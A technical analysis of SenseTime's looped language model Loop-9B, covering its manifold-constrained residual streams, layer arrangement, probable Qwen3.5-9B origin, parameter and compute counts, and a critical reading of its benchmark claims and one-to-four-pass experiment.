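| Round 3, after rows | 0.666 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

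The matrix approaches [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3]. One can predict this without doing the rounds, because rescaling a row or column never changes the product of the two diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two entries. That ratio starts at 4. In the limit, each diagonal entry is *a* and each other entry is 1 − *a*, so the ratio is *a*²/(1 − *a*)². Setting this equal to 4 gives *a*/(1 − *a*) = 2, so *a* = 2/3.

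The error in the top left entry falls from 0.051 to 0.0055 to 0.0006, about ninefold each time. This agrees with a known result cited in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*: with two streams, each round multiplies a small error by (2a − 1)², here 1/9. Convergence is much slower when *a* is close to 1. At a = 0.99 the factor is 0.96, and 20 rounds would remove only about half of a small remaining error. *TBP-mHC* (2026) also points out that no finite number of rounds guarantees exact sums. DeepSeek's procedure divides the rows last, so the row sums are correct and any remaining error is in the column sums. This is consistent with DeepSeek's measurements, in which a single step's gain differed from 1 for the backward signal.

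For two streams, the rounds aren't strictly necessary. The argument about the ratio works for any starting scores, and gives

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2))

A program could compute this once and get an exactly doubly stochastic matrix. For more streams, *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) mentions a more general formula that also avoids the repetition.

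### Loop-9B's settings

According to *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, Loop-9B uses two streams inside the loop block, with 20 Sinkhorn iterations, the same number DeepSeek uses. The Japanese site Local Model Watch lists the same settings, taken from the model's page, in *「SenseNova-Loop-9B-GGUF」ループ機構を持つマルチモーダルモデル* (2026). Each stream has 4,096 numbers, so a token's state in the loop block has 8,192. The second stream doesn't enlarge the KV cache, because attention computes keys and values from the blended input, which has the normal width.

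Each of the 20 Sinkhorn iterations rescales four numbers without running any layers, whereas a pass runs a token through 24 layers and uses about 5.6 billion parameters. SenseTime describes reading and writing around both attention and feed-forward computation, which means 96 mixings in a full forward pass (24 layers, two steps each, two passes). At 20 iterations per mixing, that makes 1,920 small rescalings for each token, or about 23,000 arithmetic operations, compared with tens of billions for the layers themselves.

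SenseTime stores most of the model in 16 bits per parameter but keeps the routing parameters, which determine the read, write and mixing weights, in 32. DeepSeek also calculates these weights in 32 bits. Small errors in them matter more than errors elsewhere because they carry into every later step. The extra precision takes little memory. If Loop-9B computes the weights as DeepSeek does, each step needs a table that turns 8,192 numbers into eight scores: two for reading, two for writing and four for mixing. The 48 steps of the loop block would have about 3.1 million routing parameters in total, or 13 megabytes.

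### Why a repeated block might need this

Looping makes unstable mixing more dangerous because the signal passes through the same group of layers again, so amplification that would happen once in an ordinary model can multiply. If one pass had DeepSeek's worst factor of 3,000, two passes could amplify a signal nine million times. With the constrained factor of 1.6, the limit would be about 2.6.

The constraint limits only the growth that comes from mixing. Layer outputs still accumulate in the streams, as in any transformer, and Loop-9B adds 112 of them per forward pass, while an unlooped model with the same layers would add 64. Z.ai, which released its looped model GLM-5.4 on 23 November according to 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), instead uses gates to limit activation growth.

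Several streams might also make the second pass more useful. With the ordinary update, a layer adds its output at the same fixed strength on both passes. *LoopCTR* (2026), a paper on a looped model that predicts clicks on advertisements and recommendations, argues that this prevents a repeated layer from controlling the flow of information differently on each pass. If the model computes its routing weights from the streams, those weights can change between passes while the parameters stay the same. The difference between the streams could also preserve some of the loop block's original input. Huginn feeds that input back in before every pass, whereas Loop-9B's second pass receives only the output of the first.

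The best evidence that loops and streams work well together comes from *Hyperloop Transformers*. Zeitoun and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained looped and ordinary models that ran the same number of layers per token. The looped models stored at most a little over half as many parameters and made three passes through their middle layers. One version of the looped model carried four streams, using them only between passes and leaving the inside of the loop block unchanged. It replaced Sinkhorn normalization with a gate between 0 and 1 that scaled each old stream, with no direct mixing between streams. The table gives perplexity at three sizes, labeled by the ordinary model's parameter count.

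| Model | 238 million | 991 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.65 | 10.19 | 8.60 |
| Ordinary with mHC | 14.55 | 10.07 | 8.57 |
| Looped | 14.85 | 10.02 | 8.68 |
| Looped with streams | 14.40 | 9.65 | 8.49 |

Streams improved the ordinary models by 0.03 to 0.12 and the looped ones by 0.19 to 0.45. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because the two kinds of model used different versions of hyper-connections, and the looped version also got a signal that marks the pass. But they suggest that streams make up for part of what a model loses by sharing weights. Streams helped with every number of passes from two to six, and training was almost as fast as for a plain looped model.

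Longer training weakened the result. When the researchers trained the smallest models on 100 billion tokens instead of 12.5 billion, the ordinary model reached 12.15, the looped one 12.56 and the looped one with streams 12.19. The streams still helped the looped model by about as much as before, but not by enough to beat the ordinary one. Commercial models usually train on far more text per parameter than the short runs used, so the longer run is probably the better guide to Loop-9B.

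Streams also reduced the quality that looped models lost when compressed. At the largest size, storing weights in 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.11 for the ordinary model, 0.29 for the plain looped model and 0.10 for the looped model with streams. At the two smaller sizes, streams made the increase smaller, but it was still larger than the ordinary model's. This matters for Loop-9B because SenseTime also distributes it in a 4-bit version.

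Schwethelm and colleagues also tested streams between passes, and their results allow a rough estimate for Loop-9B. At their exponent of 0.65, a second pass through 5.6 billion parameters is equivalent to adding about 3.2 billion parameters, compared with 2.1 billion without the streams. This assumes that mixing inside the loop block works as well as mixing between passes, which the researchers didn't test.

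*Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares streams with attention residuals, another way to carry more information from pass to pass. Attention residuals keep the original input and the output of every earlier pass through the block. Before each new pass, the model scores these stored items and takes a weighted average. The model can go back to any earlier result this way, but the store grows with every pass, while two streams always take the same space.

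In its release text, SenseTime reports no test of Loop-9B without mHC. The published experiment compares one to four passes, using what the company calls the original 9B model as the one-pass baseline. SenseTime says it kept the training data and other settings the same, but doesn't specify whether that baseline had two streams. If it had only one, some of the improvement SenseTime attributes to looping may come from mHC. Retraining the two-pass model with ordinary residual updates would show how much mHC contributes.

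## The Preview of early November 2026 and how the model is built

SenseTime had tested the effect of mHC two weeks earlier, on the Preview, whose Hugging Face page was online by 2 November 2026. In its announcement, SenseNova reported that adding mHC raised the model's score by 4.42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and by 13.34 points on TeamBench, which tests multi-step agent tasks. The GPQA gain is about nine questions. Chance alone moves a score on 198 questions by around three points, so one run of each model would be only weak evidence that mHC helped. The TeamBench gain is less likely to be due to chance, and mHC may well account for part of Loop-9B's advantage over an ordinary model of its size.

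The main claim for the Preview was that a model with nine billion parameters could match one with 27 billion. SenseNova reported that the Preview beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on WorkBuddy Bench, RaccoonPPT Bench and AutomationBench, which cover office work and automation. Raccoon is also the name of SenseTime's office assistant. SenseNova added that the community still lacked a looped model fit for everyday use, and presented the Preview as filling that gap. It overlooked Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that had been available since July, though the Preview is three times as large and also accepts images.

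The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and sell the model, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. SenseNova called the Preview only a starting point and said it next wanted to try larger looped models, a number of passes that adapts to the task, and DSA, presumably DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones. The full release on 17 November included none of these and kept the Preview's design, with the same loop, two streams and default of two passes.

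### From layer 0 to layer 31 in 56 steps

SenseTime numbers the layers from 0 to 31 and writes the loop's range as [4, 28), which includes 4 but not 28. In the earlier example, "13 times 7 equals", the hidden state of "equals" goes through layers 0 to 3 and then layers 4 to 27. The output of layer 27 returns to layer 4 and goes through the same 24 layers again, then continues through layers 28 to 31 to the output head. The total is 4 + 24 + 24 + 4 = 56 layer runs.

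If A stands for the four opening layers, B for the loop block, C for the four closing layers and x for the token's entry in the embedding table, the whole path is

h = A(x)
final hidden state = C(B(B(h)))

*SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* defines the loop as the middle part, B(B(h)). The notation omits B's dependence on other tokens through attention. It also omits the two residual streams inside the loop block, which require the model to turn one hidden state into two before layer 4 and combine them before layer 28.

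A second SenseTime release confirms the order. On 20 November the company published DFlash2, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that Loop-9B can check them together, which speeds up writing. DFlash2 bases its guesses on Loop-9B's hidden states at positions 3, 27, 51 and 54, according to Local Model Watch's *「SenseNova-Loop-9B-DFlash2」テキスト生成の推論を加速するドラフトモデル* (2026). Loop-9B has no layer 51 or 54, so the positions must count layer runs:

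| Layer runs | Stored layers | Part of the path | DFlash2 reads at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–3 | Opening | 3 |
| 4–27 | 4–27 | First pass | 27 |
| 28–51 | 4–27 | Second pass | 51 |
| 52–55 | 28–31 | Closing | 54 |

The first three positions are where the opening, the first pass and the second pass end. Run 54 is layer 30, the second-to-last layer. DFlash2 also takes the final hidden state after its last rescaling.

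Software has to follow this order too. A program that ignored the loop would run each of the 32 stored layers once, which SenseTime did not train these weights to do. The model's settings therefore specify which layers are looped and the number of passes, and the sample code downloads SenseTime's implementation along with the weights.

The main settings, from the model card as reproduced in Local Model Watch's *SenseNova-Loop-9B AWQ量子化版モデル* (2026), are these:

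| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Stored layers | 32 |
| Loop block | Layers 4–27, two passes |
| Layer runs per forward pass | 56 |
| Hidden size (numbers per hidden state) | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward size | 12,288 |
| Vocabulary | 248,320 |
| Attention heads in full-attention layers | 16 |
| KV heads in full-attention layers | 4 |
| Residual streams in the loop block | 2 |
| Maximum context | 512K tokens |

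A full-attention layer has 16 attention heads working in parallel, not just one as in the simplified account above. Each head compares its own query with the earlier keys, so one head's query might match numbers while another's matches the verb. To save memory, the heads share keys and values in groups of four. The layer therefore stores four sets per token instead of 16, which cuts the KV cache to a quarter of the size.

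### Three linear layers, then one full

The 32 layers form eight groups of four. In each group, the first three layers use linear attention and the fourth uses full attention, so the full-attention layers are numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on to 31, counting from 0. The loop block contains six of the eight groups and runs twice, so a forward pass runs full-attention layers 14 times (1 + 6 + 6 + 1) and linear-attention layers 42 times.

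This ratio matters most for long texts. If each of the 16 heads handles 256 numbers (16 × 256 = 4,096), comparing a token with one earlier token and adding in its value takes 8,192 multiplications per full-attention run, or about 115,000 over all 14 runs. The model's other work, mostly multiplying hidden states by weights, takes about 13 billion multiplications per token however long the text is. Full attention therefore takes more multiplications than the other work once the text is longer than about 114,000 tokens. If all 56 runs used full attention, that point would come at about 29,000 tokens. At 512K tokens, even 14 runs of full attention would take more than four times as many multiplications as the other work.

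The memory that SenseTime quotes for long texts implies that the two passes keep separate keys and values, so a full-attention layer has different information to use on the second pass. When the model processes "equals", layer 7 first uses the representations of "13" and "7" after seven layer runs, then on the second pass uses their representations after 31. The same weights can therefore pick up something that didn't exist on the first pass, such as a partial product that the model computed in between.

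SenseTime does not name its type of linear attention in the release text. The likely candidate is Gated DeltaNet, the type in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which Loop-9B resembles in every dimension SenseTime has published. Whereas the simplest linear attention only ever adds to its table *S*, Gated DeltaNet first checks what the table already holds for the new key *k*, then writes only the difference from the new value *v*:

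S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. Lowering α weakens everything stored in the table, and β sets how completely the new value replaces the old one. Suppose a program contains "x = 3" and later "x = 5", both lines produce the same key, of length one, and the values are 3 and 5. Plain linear attention adds the values and returns 8 for x, while Gated DeltaNet, with α and β both at 1, returns 5. Similar keys can still interfere, but a full-attention layer in every group lets the model look up the exact earlier token.

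The borders of the loop block fall between groups, so both passes have the same arrangement of attention. A block of 25 layers, from 4 to 28, would put four linear layers in a row where layer 28 leads back to layer 4. A block of 23 layers, from 5 to 27, would leave only two. The block's length matters more for this spacing than where it starts. Layers 5 to 28 would also keep the spacing, because there are 24 of them. Starting at a border also makes each pass end with full attention, so the hidden state has just had access to every earlier token before the next pass begins.

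The block's length may also help with the mismatch that researchers found when they converted ordinary models. Layer 4 gets its input from layer 3 on the first pass and from layer 27 on the second. Layers 3 and 27 both use full attention, so their outputs may be more alike than those of a full-attention layer and a linear-attention layer. Nobody has published a test of this for Loop-9B.

### How a picture becomes tokens

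The sample code on SenseNova's page for the Preview sends a photograph with the question "What animal is on the candy?" A language model's layers can't work on pixels directly, so models of this kind use a separate network, called an image encoder, to convert the picture into a form the layers can process.

The encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. A final step gives each list the length that the language model requires, which in Loop-9B is 4,096. The model then places these lists in the same sequence as the words of the question and processes them like entries from the embedding table. If each square covers 32 × 32 pixels, for example, a picture of 1,024 × 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 image tokens. When the model processes the word "animal", it can then use information from the squares that show the candy, just as it uses information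 from earlier words.

An image token carries more detail than a word token because its 4,096 numbers can take any values and don't have to match one of the 248,320 entries in the vocabulary. From layer 0 onward the model treats it like any other token, so it also goes through the loop block twice. A picture of 768 tokens takes about as much computation to read as 768 tokens of text, and looping increases the computation for both by the same factor. The encoder runs only once, since the loop covers only layers of the language model. The output head scores only entries in the vocabulary, so Loop-9B can produce a picture only by writing code for one.

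### Where the weights came from

According to the Preview announcement, SenseNova built Loop-9B from an existing model of about nine billion parameters, keeping its first four and last four layers as they were and turning the middle layers into the loop block. Neither the announcement nor the release text of 17 November names the base model, which the release text calls only "the original 9B model" (原版 9B 模型).

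Loop-9B's published settings resemble those of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which also has 32 layers in groups of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer. One way to test the resemblance is to calculate a parameter count from Loop-9B's settings and compare it with a known count for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Part | Parameters in each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 1,017,118,720 | 1 | 1,017,118,720 |
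| Output head | 1,017,118,720 | 1 | 1,017,118,720 |
| Feed-forward networks | 150,994,944 | 32 | 4,831,838,208 |
| Linear attention | 67,403,968 | 24 | 1,617,695,232 |
| Full attention | 58,720,768 | 8 | 469,766,144 |
| Rescaling factors | 4,096 | 65 | 266,240 |
| Total | | | 8,953,803,264 |

The embedding table and the output head each have 248,320 × 4,096 parameters. A feed-forward network has three matrices of 4,096 × 12,288. One expands the hidden state, a second produces a gate that strengthens or weakens each expanded number, and a third shrinks the result. SenseTime's table of settings omits the dimensions of the attention heads, so the two attention rows use those of Qwen3.5. Its full-attention heads handle 256 numbers each, with a gate on the output. Its linear-attention layers have 16 heads for queries and keys and 32 for values, each handling 128 numbers.

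The total exactly matches the one listed for *HybridDiffusion 9B*, a text-only model that other developers built on Qwen3.5-9B. Even a small difference in dimensions would break the match, because changing the feed-forward size from 12,288 to 12,289 would change the total by 393,216 parameters. Loop-9B's published dimensions are therefore those of Qwen3.5-9B, with a loop and a second stream added.

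The shared vocabulary size is stronger evidence of a link between the models than the other dimensions. Many unrelated models share hidden sizes such as 4,096 because they suit the hardware. But a vocabulary depends on the developer's choice of text and method, and two companies working separately would rarely arrive at 248,320 entries. Some of those entries are padding, which weakens the evidence slightly because a somewhat smaller vocabulary could have been rounded up to the same figure. Both models also accept images, as shown by a sample request in *Qwen3.5 9B*, a copy of Alibaba's model page.

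The matching dimensions and SenseNova's statement that it started from a nine-billion-parameter model make Qwen3.5-9B the most likely base. This remains an inference, because SenseTime could have trained its own base with the same dimensions using Alibaba's design and vocabulary. Both models are free to download, so anyone could settle the question by comparing their embedding tables or first four layers. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, so the 4,096 numbers for the word "equals" should be similar in both models if SenseTime started from Qwen3.5-9B, and unrelated if it trained its own base.

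With this origin, most of Loop-9B's knowledge of facts and languages would come from Alibaba's training, which didn't involve looping. The model therefore provides evidence about converting a good ordinary model, but little about training a looped one from the start. If SenseTime's one-pass baseline, "the original 9B model", is the base exactly as SenseTime found it, some of the looped model's lead may come from SenseTime's additional training. But SenseTime says it kept the training data the same, which suggests that the baseline got that training too.

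### Training the converted model

Converting a trained model avoids the most difficult phase of looped training. *LoopCoder* attributes the scarcity of large looped models to severe instability when the training signal travels back through repeated layers. Its developers also started with an ordinary model, but after converting it they did a full training run on more than 12 trillion tokens of code and other text.

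The difficulty comes from sharing weights between passes. In training, a program measures the error in the model's prediction and works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce it. In an ordinary model each weight gets one such correction per token. A weight in Loop-9B's loop block gets two, one for its part in each pass, and the program adds them up:

total correction = correction from the first pass + correction from the second pass

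If the first pass would raise the weight by 0.3 and the second would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for the first pass and the wrong direction for the second. The correction for the first pass also has to travel back through all 24 layers of the second, which can distort it. A converted model at least starts with weights that already work for the first pass. Training then has to make them useful on the second pass without making them worse on the first.

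SenseTime has published only an outline of its own training. According to *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, the data included text, images, code and records of tool use. These records show a whole task step by step: the request, the model's call to a search engine or a command line, the result, and what the model did next. They teach a model to act on results it couldn't have known in advance. The release doesn't give the number of training tokens, the proportions of the four kinds of data or the computing power used, so outsiders can't yet estimate what the conversion cost.

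The training also extended the context to 512K tokens. HybridDiffusion 9B is set up for 262,144, half as much, so if Qwen3.5-9B was the base, SenseTime probably doubled its original context length. A model can accept a long text without being able to use all of it. It has to learn in training how to find one sentence among half a million tokens, and the maximum length doesn't show how well Loop-9B does this.

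Between the Preview and the full release, SenseTime worked on agent tasks, code and data analysis without changing the architecture. Both versions make two passes through the middle layers, so any difference between their scores comes from training or test conditions, not from looping.

### What the 14.6 billion figure counts

The parameter table makes it possible to check SenseTime's count of effective parameters. The loop block contains 24 feed-forward networks, 18 linear-attention units and 6 full-attention units. In millions of parameters, that is

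24 × 151.0 + 18 × 67.4 + 6 × 58.7 ≈ 5,190

Counting the loop block a second time adds 5.19 billion parameters to the language model's 8.95 billion, for a total of 14.14 billion. SenseTime's figure is about 14.6 billion, and the missing 0.46 billion is a normal size for an image encoder, which the table leaves out. With an encoder of that size, Loop-9B would store about 9.4 billion parameters, which SenseTime rounds down to nine. (Hugging Face labels the Preview as 10 billion, so its files may contain other parts.) Subtracting 9 from 14.6 therefore gives a slightly high figure for the loop block, 5.6 billion, and a layer has about 216 million parameters, not 230 million.

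As a measure of computation, 14.6 billion is roughly right but somewhat too high, because it includes the embedding table, where the model only looks up one row of 4,096 numbers, and the image encoder, which isn't used for text. Without these two parts, Loop-9B performs about 13.1 billion weight multiplications per text token: 6.9 billion for one run through all 32 layers, 5.2 billion for the second pass and 1.0 billion for the output head. Without the loop, the total would be 7.9 billion. The loop makes the layers do exactly 56/32 = 1.75 times as much work, but a forward pass on a short text takes only about 1.65 times as much computation because the output head still runs once. An ordinary model with 27 billion parameters needs about twice as much computation per token as Loop-9B.

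The 14.6 billion figure does not measure how much the model knows, because the second pass reuses the same 5.19 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small models store two bits of knowledge per stored parameter. If that holds at this size, Loop-9B's 9.4 billion parameters could hold about 19 billion bits of memorized facts, compared with 29 billion for an ordinary model with 14.6 billion parameters.

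For predicting text in general, the loop's benefit should be somewhere in between. Correcting the size of the loop block slightly lowers the earlier estimates based on Schwethelm and colleagues' exponents. Without extra streams, the second pass should help as much as 1.9 billion additional parameters, or 3.0 billion with them. Loop-9B would then predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 11 or 12 billion parameters. But the exponents come from models trained from scratch, and a converted model may not follow them.

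## The full release of 17 November 2026, its test scores and the effect of more passes

On the evening of Tuesday 17 November, SenseTime released the weights and code of the full model, along with an official 4-bit version. Files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, followed within a day. Local Model Watch lists both compressed versions under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as the Preview. The full model also has the same architecture as the Preview, but most of its test scores are different.

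The announcement, *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, highlights two of them. In NL2Repo, a model has to build a whole code repository from a description in ordinary language. Loop-9B scored 41.36, against 44.60 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has three times as many parameters. AIDABench tests data analysis, including answering questions about data and drawing charts. Loop-9B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-27B on it, 65.31 to 65.01. Local Model Watch reproduces these and four other results from SenseTime's model card. A dash marks a figure that the site doesn't give.

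| Test | Task | Loop-9B | Preview | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | Build a code repository from a description | 41.36 | – | 44.60 |
| AIDABench | Analyse data | 65.31 | – | 65.01 |
| AutomationBench | Automate work tasks | 36.67 | 14.33 | 36.67 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish jobs by running commands in a terminal | 59.55 | 40.45 | – |
| GAIA | Research real-world questions with search and other tools | 69.90 | 37.86 | – |
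| BIRD | Turn a question into a database query | 72.34 | 71.38 | – |

These are scores for the 16-bit model. The 4-bit version may do slightly differently, as Local Model Watch points out.

### The gains over the Preview

Three of the four tests with a Preview score show very large gains. The scores suggest roughly how many tasks each test had, because only certain fractions produce these decimals. Terminal-Bench's 59.55 and 40.45 match 53 and 36 successes out of 89, GAIA's scores match 72 and 39 out of 103, and AutomationBench's match 110 and 43 out of 300. With 89 or 103 tasks, chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about seven points, so it is unlikely to explain the gains of 19 points on Terminal-Bench and 32 on GAIA. On AutomationBench the gain was 22 points, and chance would typically account for three or four.

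The loop can't be the cause of the gains, since both versions make two passes. The score on BIRD, where a model can answer each question with a single query, rose by less than one point. The other three tests require a series of actions, each of which depends on the result of the last. SenseTime's additional training therefore seems to have improved the model's handling of tools more than its underlying knowledge of subjects such as databases.

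In this kind of work, a small fault such as a wrongly formatted search request makes a model fail the task even if it has identified where to find the answer. Training can remove such faults quickly, which may be how the GAIA score nearly doubled between two releases about two weeks apart. SenseTime may also have started the new training before it published the Preview.

### What "comparable to a 27B model" means

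SenseTime says Loop-9B performs on a par with Qwen3.8-27B. TechNode limits the claim to "selected agent and data-analysis benchmarks". Local Model Watch gives scores for both models on three tests. Loop-9B is 0.30 points ahead on one, level on another, and 3.24 points behind on the third.

The 0.30-point lead on AIDABench is too small to mean anything. If each task is scored pass or fail, a test would need about 50,000 tasks before a difference that small matched the typical effect of chance. AutomationBench has 300 tasks, so chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about four points, and either model could be several points better despite the tie. The results support the claim that the two models are close on these tests, which is a good result for a model with a third of the parameters.

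SenseTime's comparison model had also changed since the Preview. In early November, SenseNova compared the Preview with an older Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-27B, and reported a win on AutomationBench. The later table gives the Preview 14.33 on that test and Qwen3.8-27B 36.67. If SenseTime ran the test the same way both times, Qwen3.5-27B must have scored below 14.33, more than 22 points behind the newer model of the same size, so "27B-level" described two very different levels of ability within the same month.

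This also weakens the case that looping closed the gap. On AutomationBench, one looped model scored far below Qwen3.8-27B, while another with the same architecture matched it. Training accounted for a 22-point difference with the number of passes unchanged. Crediting the loop with closing the gap would require results from an ordinary nine-billion-parameter model given the same training.

The choice of tests also affects the comparison. Suppose that a small model is truly three points worse than a large one on average, but that the gap varies from test to test with a standard deviation of eight points. The small model would then match or beat the large one on about 35% of tests. A company that ran 20 tests would have about seven favourable results to choose from, all of which could be accurate. Nothing indicates that SenseTime hid bad results, and its announcement included a test that Loop-9B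 lost. But it compared the models on agent tasks, coding and data analysis, the areas it had just been training for.

None of the six tests mainly measures recall of facts, where looping helps least and an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model should have a large advantage. The tests also barely measure how well the model handles images or very long texts. GAIA includes questions with pictures and other files, but a widely used text-only selection has 103 questions, so SenseTime probably left the pictures out.

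Two models with equal scores may have used different amounts of computation. Loop-9B needs about half as much computation per token as an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, but it loses that saving if it takes twice as many tokens to finish the same job. This could easily happen in agent work, where a model may try a command, read the error message and try again. SenseTime's announcement doesn't give the number of tokens or steps either model used. It also omits the time limits, the number of attempts and the agent software (the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results), all of which can affect a score.

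No independent evaluation of Loop-9B seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and user reports are scarce. A copy of the Preview's Hugging Face page from around its release shows 165 likes and four discussion threads. In late November, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 was the second mention of looped transformers he had seen in a week, after a model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November. Neither mention was of Loop-9B, which suggests it attracted little attention among English-speaking developers, though one blogger's reading is weak evidence.

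### One to four passes

SenseTime's most useful evidence about looping comes from an experiment that varied the number of passes from one to four. According to *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, SenseTime kept the training data and other settings the same and increased the number of passes in training and use together, so the four-pass result comes from a model trained with four passes.

The experiment doesn't support running the downloaded model with more than the standard two passes. Local Model Watch reports that three or four passes improve the scores, which a reader could take as advice to change the setting. But SenseTime trained the released weights for two passes, so the layers have never had to process the output of a third. Ouro, which was trained with four passes, got worse when its developers ran it with eight.

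The four tests peaked at different points:

| Test | Task | Best number of passes | Gain over one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDABench-QA | Answer questions about data | 3 | 6.42% |
| WorkBuddy-office | Office work | 3 | 16.93% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | Solve competitive programming problems | 4 | 8.10% |
| AIDABench data visualization | Draw charts from data | 4 | 8.55% |

Scores on all four tests rose over the full range of passes, which SenseTime describes as an upward trend, but on the first two tests the fourth pass brought no further improvement. On the other two, according to SenseTime, going from two passes to four raised the scores by only 1.04 and 1.35 percentage points.

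These last figures allow an estimate of how much of the gain came from the second pass, but the estimate depends on whether the percentages are relative or in points. An increase of 8.10% on a score of 60 could mean 8.10 points, for a new score of 68.10, or 8.10% of 60, for a new score of 64.86. SenseTime writes "%" for the gains over one pass and "percentage points" (个百分点) for the gains from two passes to four, which suggests that the gains over one pass are relative. This isn't certain, because many writers also use the percent sign for points.

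If the percentages are points, the second pass contributed 8.10 − 1.04 = 7.06 points on LiveCodeBench. If they are relative, the answer depends on the one-pass score *b*:

gain from the second pass = 0.081b − 1.04

The table works this out for two possible values of *b*, 40 and 60, which are only examples.

| Test and reading of the percentage | Total gain, one pass to four | From the second pass | Share |
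|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, points | 8.10 | 7.06 | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, relative, b = 60 | 4.86 | 3.82 | 79% |
| LiveCodeBench, relative, b = 40 | 3.24 | 2.20 | 68% |
| Data visualization, points | 8.55 | 7.20 | 84% |
| Data visualization, relative, b = 60 | 5.13 | 3.78 | 74% |
| Data visualization, relative, b = 40 | 3.42 | 2.07 | 61% |

Most of the gain on both LiveCodeBench and data visualization almost certainly came from the second pass. The second pass would account for less than half of the gain only if the one-pass model scored below about 26 on LiveCodeBench, or below about 32 on data visualization, and scores that low are unlikely for a recent model of this size.

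The gain from two passes to four may be partly or wholly luck. If two equally good models each try all 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench's sixth release once, their scores will typically differ by about two points, twice the 1.04-point gain that SenseTime measured. Reporting each test's score at whichever number of passes did best also inflates the figures a little. If two, three and four passes were equally good and each score had a chance error of two points, the best of the three would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

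SenseTime's figures give little reason to expect large gains beyond four passes, although the company calls the experiment only a starting point and expects more from deeper loops. One way to estimate those gains is to assume that each extra pass adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. If the LiveCodeBench percentages are points, that fraction has to be about 0.13 for the third and fourth passes to add 1.04 points together, and all later passes would add about 0.02 points. If the percentages are relative and the one-pass score is 60, the later passes would add about 0.05 points, and about 0.1 for data visualization. These estimates rest on only two measured gains per test, and a different training method could change the pattern.

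Another laboratory also found that the second pass matters most. *LoopCoder-v2* trained seven-billion-parameter coding models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, with different numbers of passes and the same fine-tuning afterwards. A second pass raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 43.0 to 64.4. On Multi-SWE, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 31.0. Models with three or more passes did worse than the one with two.

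Extra passes probably look worse in LoopCoder-v2 than they would in Loop-9B. To save time, LoopCoder-v2 overlaps the passes of neighbouring tokens, which creates a mismatch in position between each pass and the next. The harm from this mismatch stays roughly constant while the benefit of each further pass shrinks, so the harm soon outweighs the benefit. Loop-9B avoids the mismatch because its second pass starts from the finished output of the first, which may be why its third and fourth passes still helped on some tests. However, LoopCoder-v2's developers also examined the hidden states and found that the second pass did most of the useful refinement, while later passes made smaller changes that went back and forth.

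### The weak point is the one-pass baseline

Most of the gain appears between one pass and two, which is also the least well controlled comparison in the experiment. The one-pass baseline may have missed the further training on code, tools and office work, and may have had only one residual stream.

SenseTime's wording mostly suggests that the baseline did get the training, because the number of passes rose from one in training as well as in use. But SenseTime also calls the baseline the "original" (原版) model, which suggests that it didn't, and doesn't clarify this in the announcement.

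Neither problem affects the comparison between two passes and four, because those models presumably all went through the conversion, saw the same data and had the same number of streams. That comparison is the best-controlled part of the experiment, and it shows gains of about one point. Some of the larger gains in the other part could come from something other than looping.

Training alone made a difference of 19 to 32 points between the Preview and the full release on three agent tests. WorkBuddy-office, where the best gain over one pass was 16.93%, is a similar test. If the baseline missed the additional training, that could explain the whole gain. This risk is smaller on LiveCodeBench, because strong base models have usually been trained on many programming problems.

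### Equal data is not equal computation

Even if every model in the experiment saw the same text, the models with more passes used more computation on each token. The compute and memory figures are based on the layer counts and the parameter estimates for the language model. The last column assumes that each pass keeps its own keys and values, as Loop-9B's memory requirements imply.

| Passes | Layer runs | Billions of weight multiplications per token | Computation relative to one pass | Full-attention runs that fill the KV cache |
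|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 2 | 56 | 13.1 | 1.65 | 14 |
| 3 | 80 | 18.3 | 2.31 | 20 |
| 4 | 104 | 23.5 | 2.96 | 26 |

Training computation grows in about the same proportion. If SenseTime trained each model on, say, 100 billion tokens, the two-pass model used as much computation as a one-pass model would need for 165 billion tokens, and the four-pass model used as much as a one-pass model would need for 296 billion. In a compute-matched comparison, the one-pass model could train on more text, or on the same text for longer, and its score might rise too.

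The extra computation could instead be used to run a model with more parameters. With two passes, Loop-9B needs as much computation per token as an ordinary model with about 14 billion parameters. With four passes, it would need as much as a model with about 25 billion, which is close to the size of the Qwen models that SenseTime uses for comparison. A four-pass version would therefore still take less storage than those models but need almost as much computation.

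The fairer comparison depends on whether the user is short of memory or computation. For someone whose graphics card can hold nine billion parameters but not 14 billion, the relevant question is whether the one-pass model could have caught up with longer training. A company that serves thousands of users from a data centre has more memory but pays for every multiplication, so the 14-billion-parameter model is the more relevant comparison for Loop-9B. SenseTime's experiment doesn't settle either question, because it limited the training text but not the computation.

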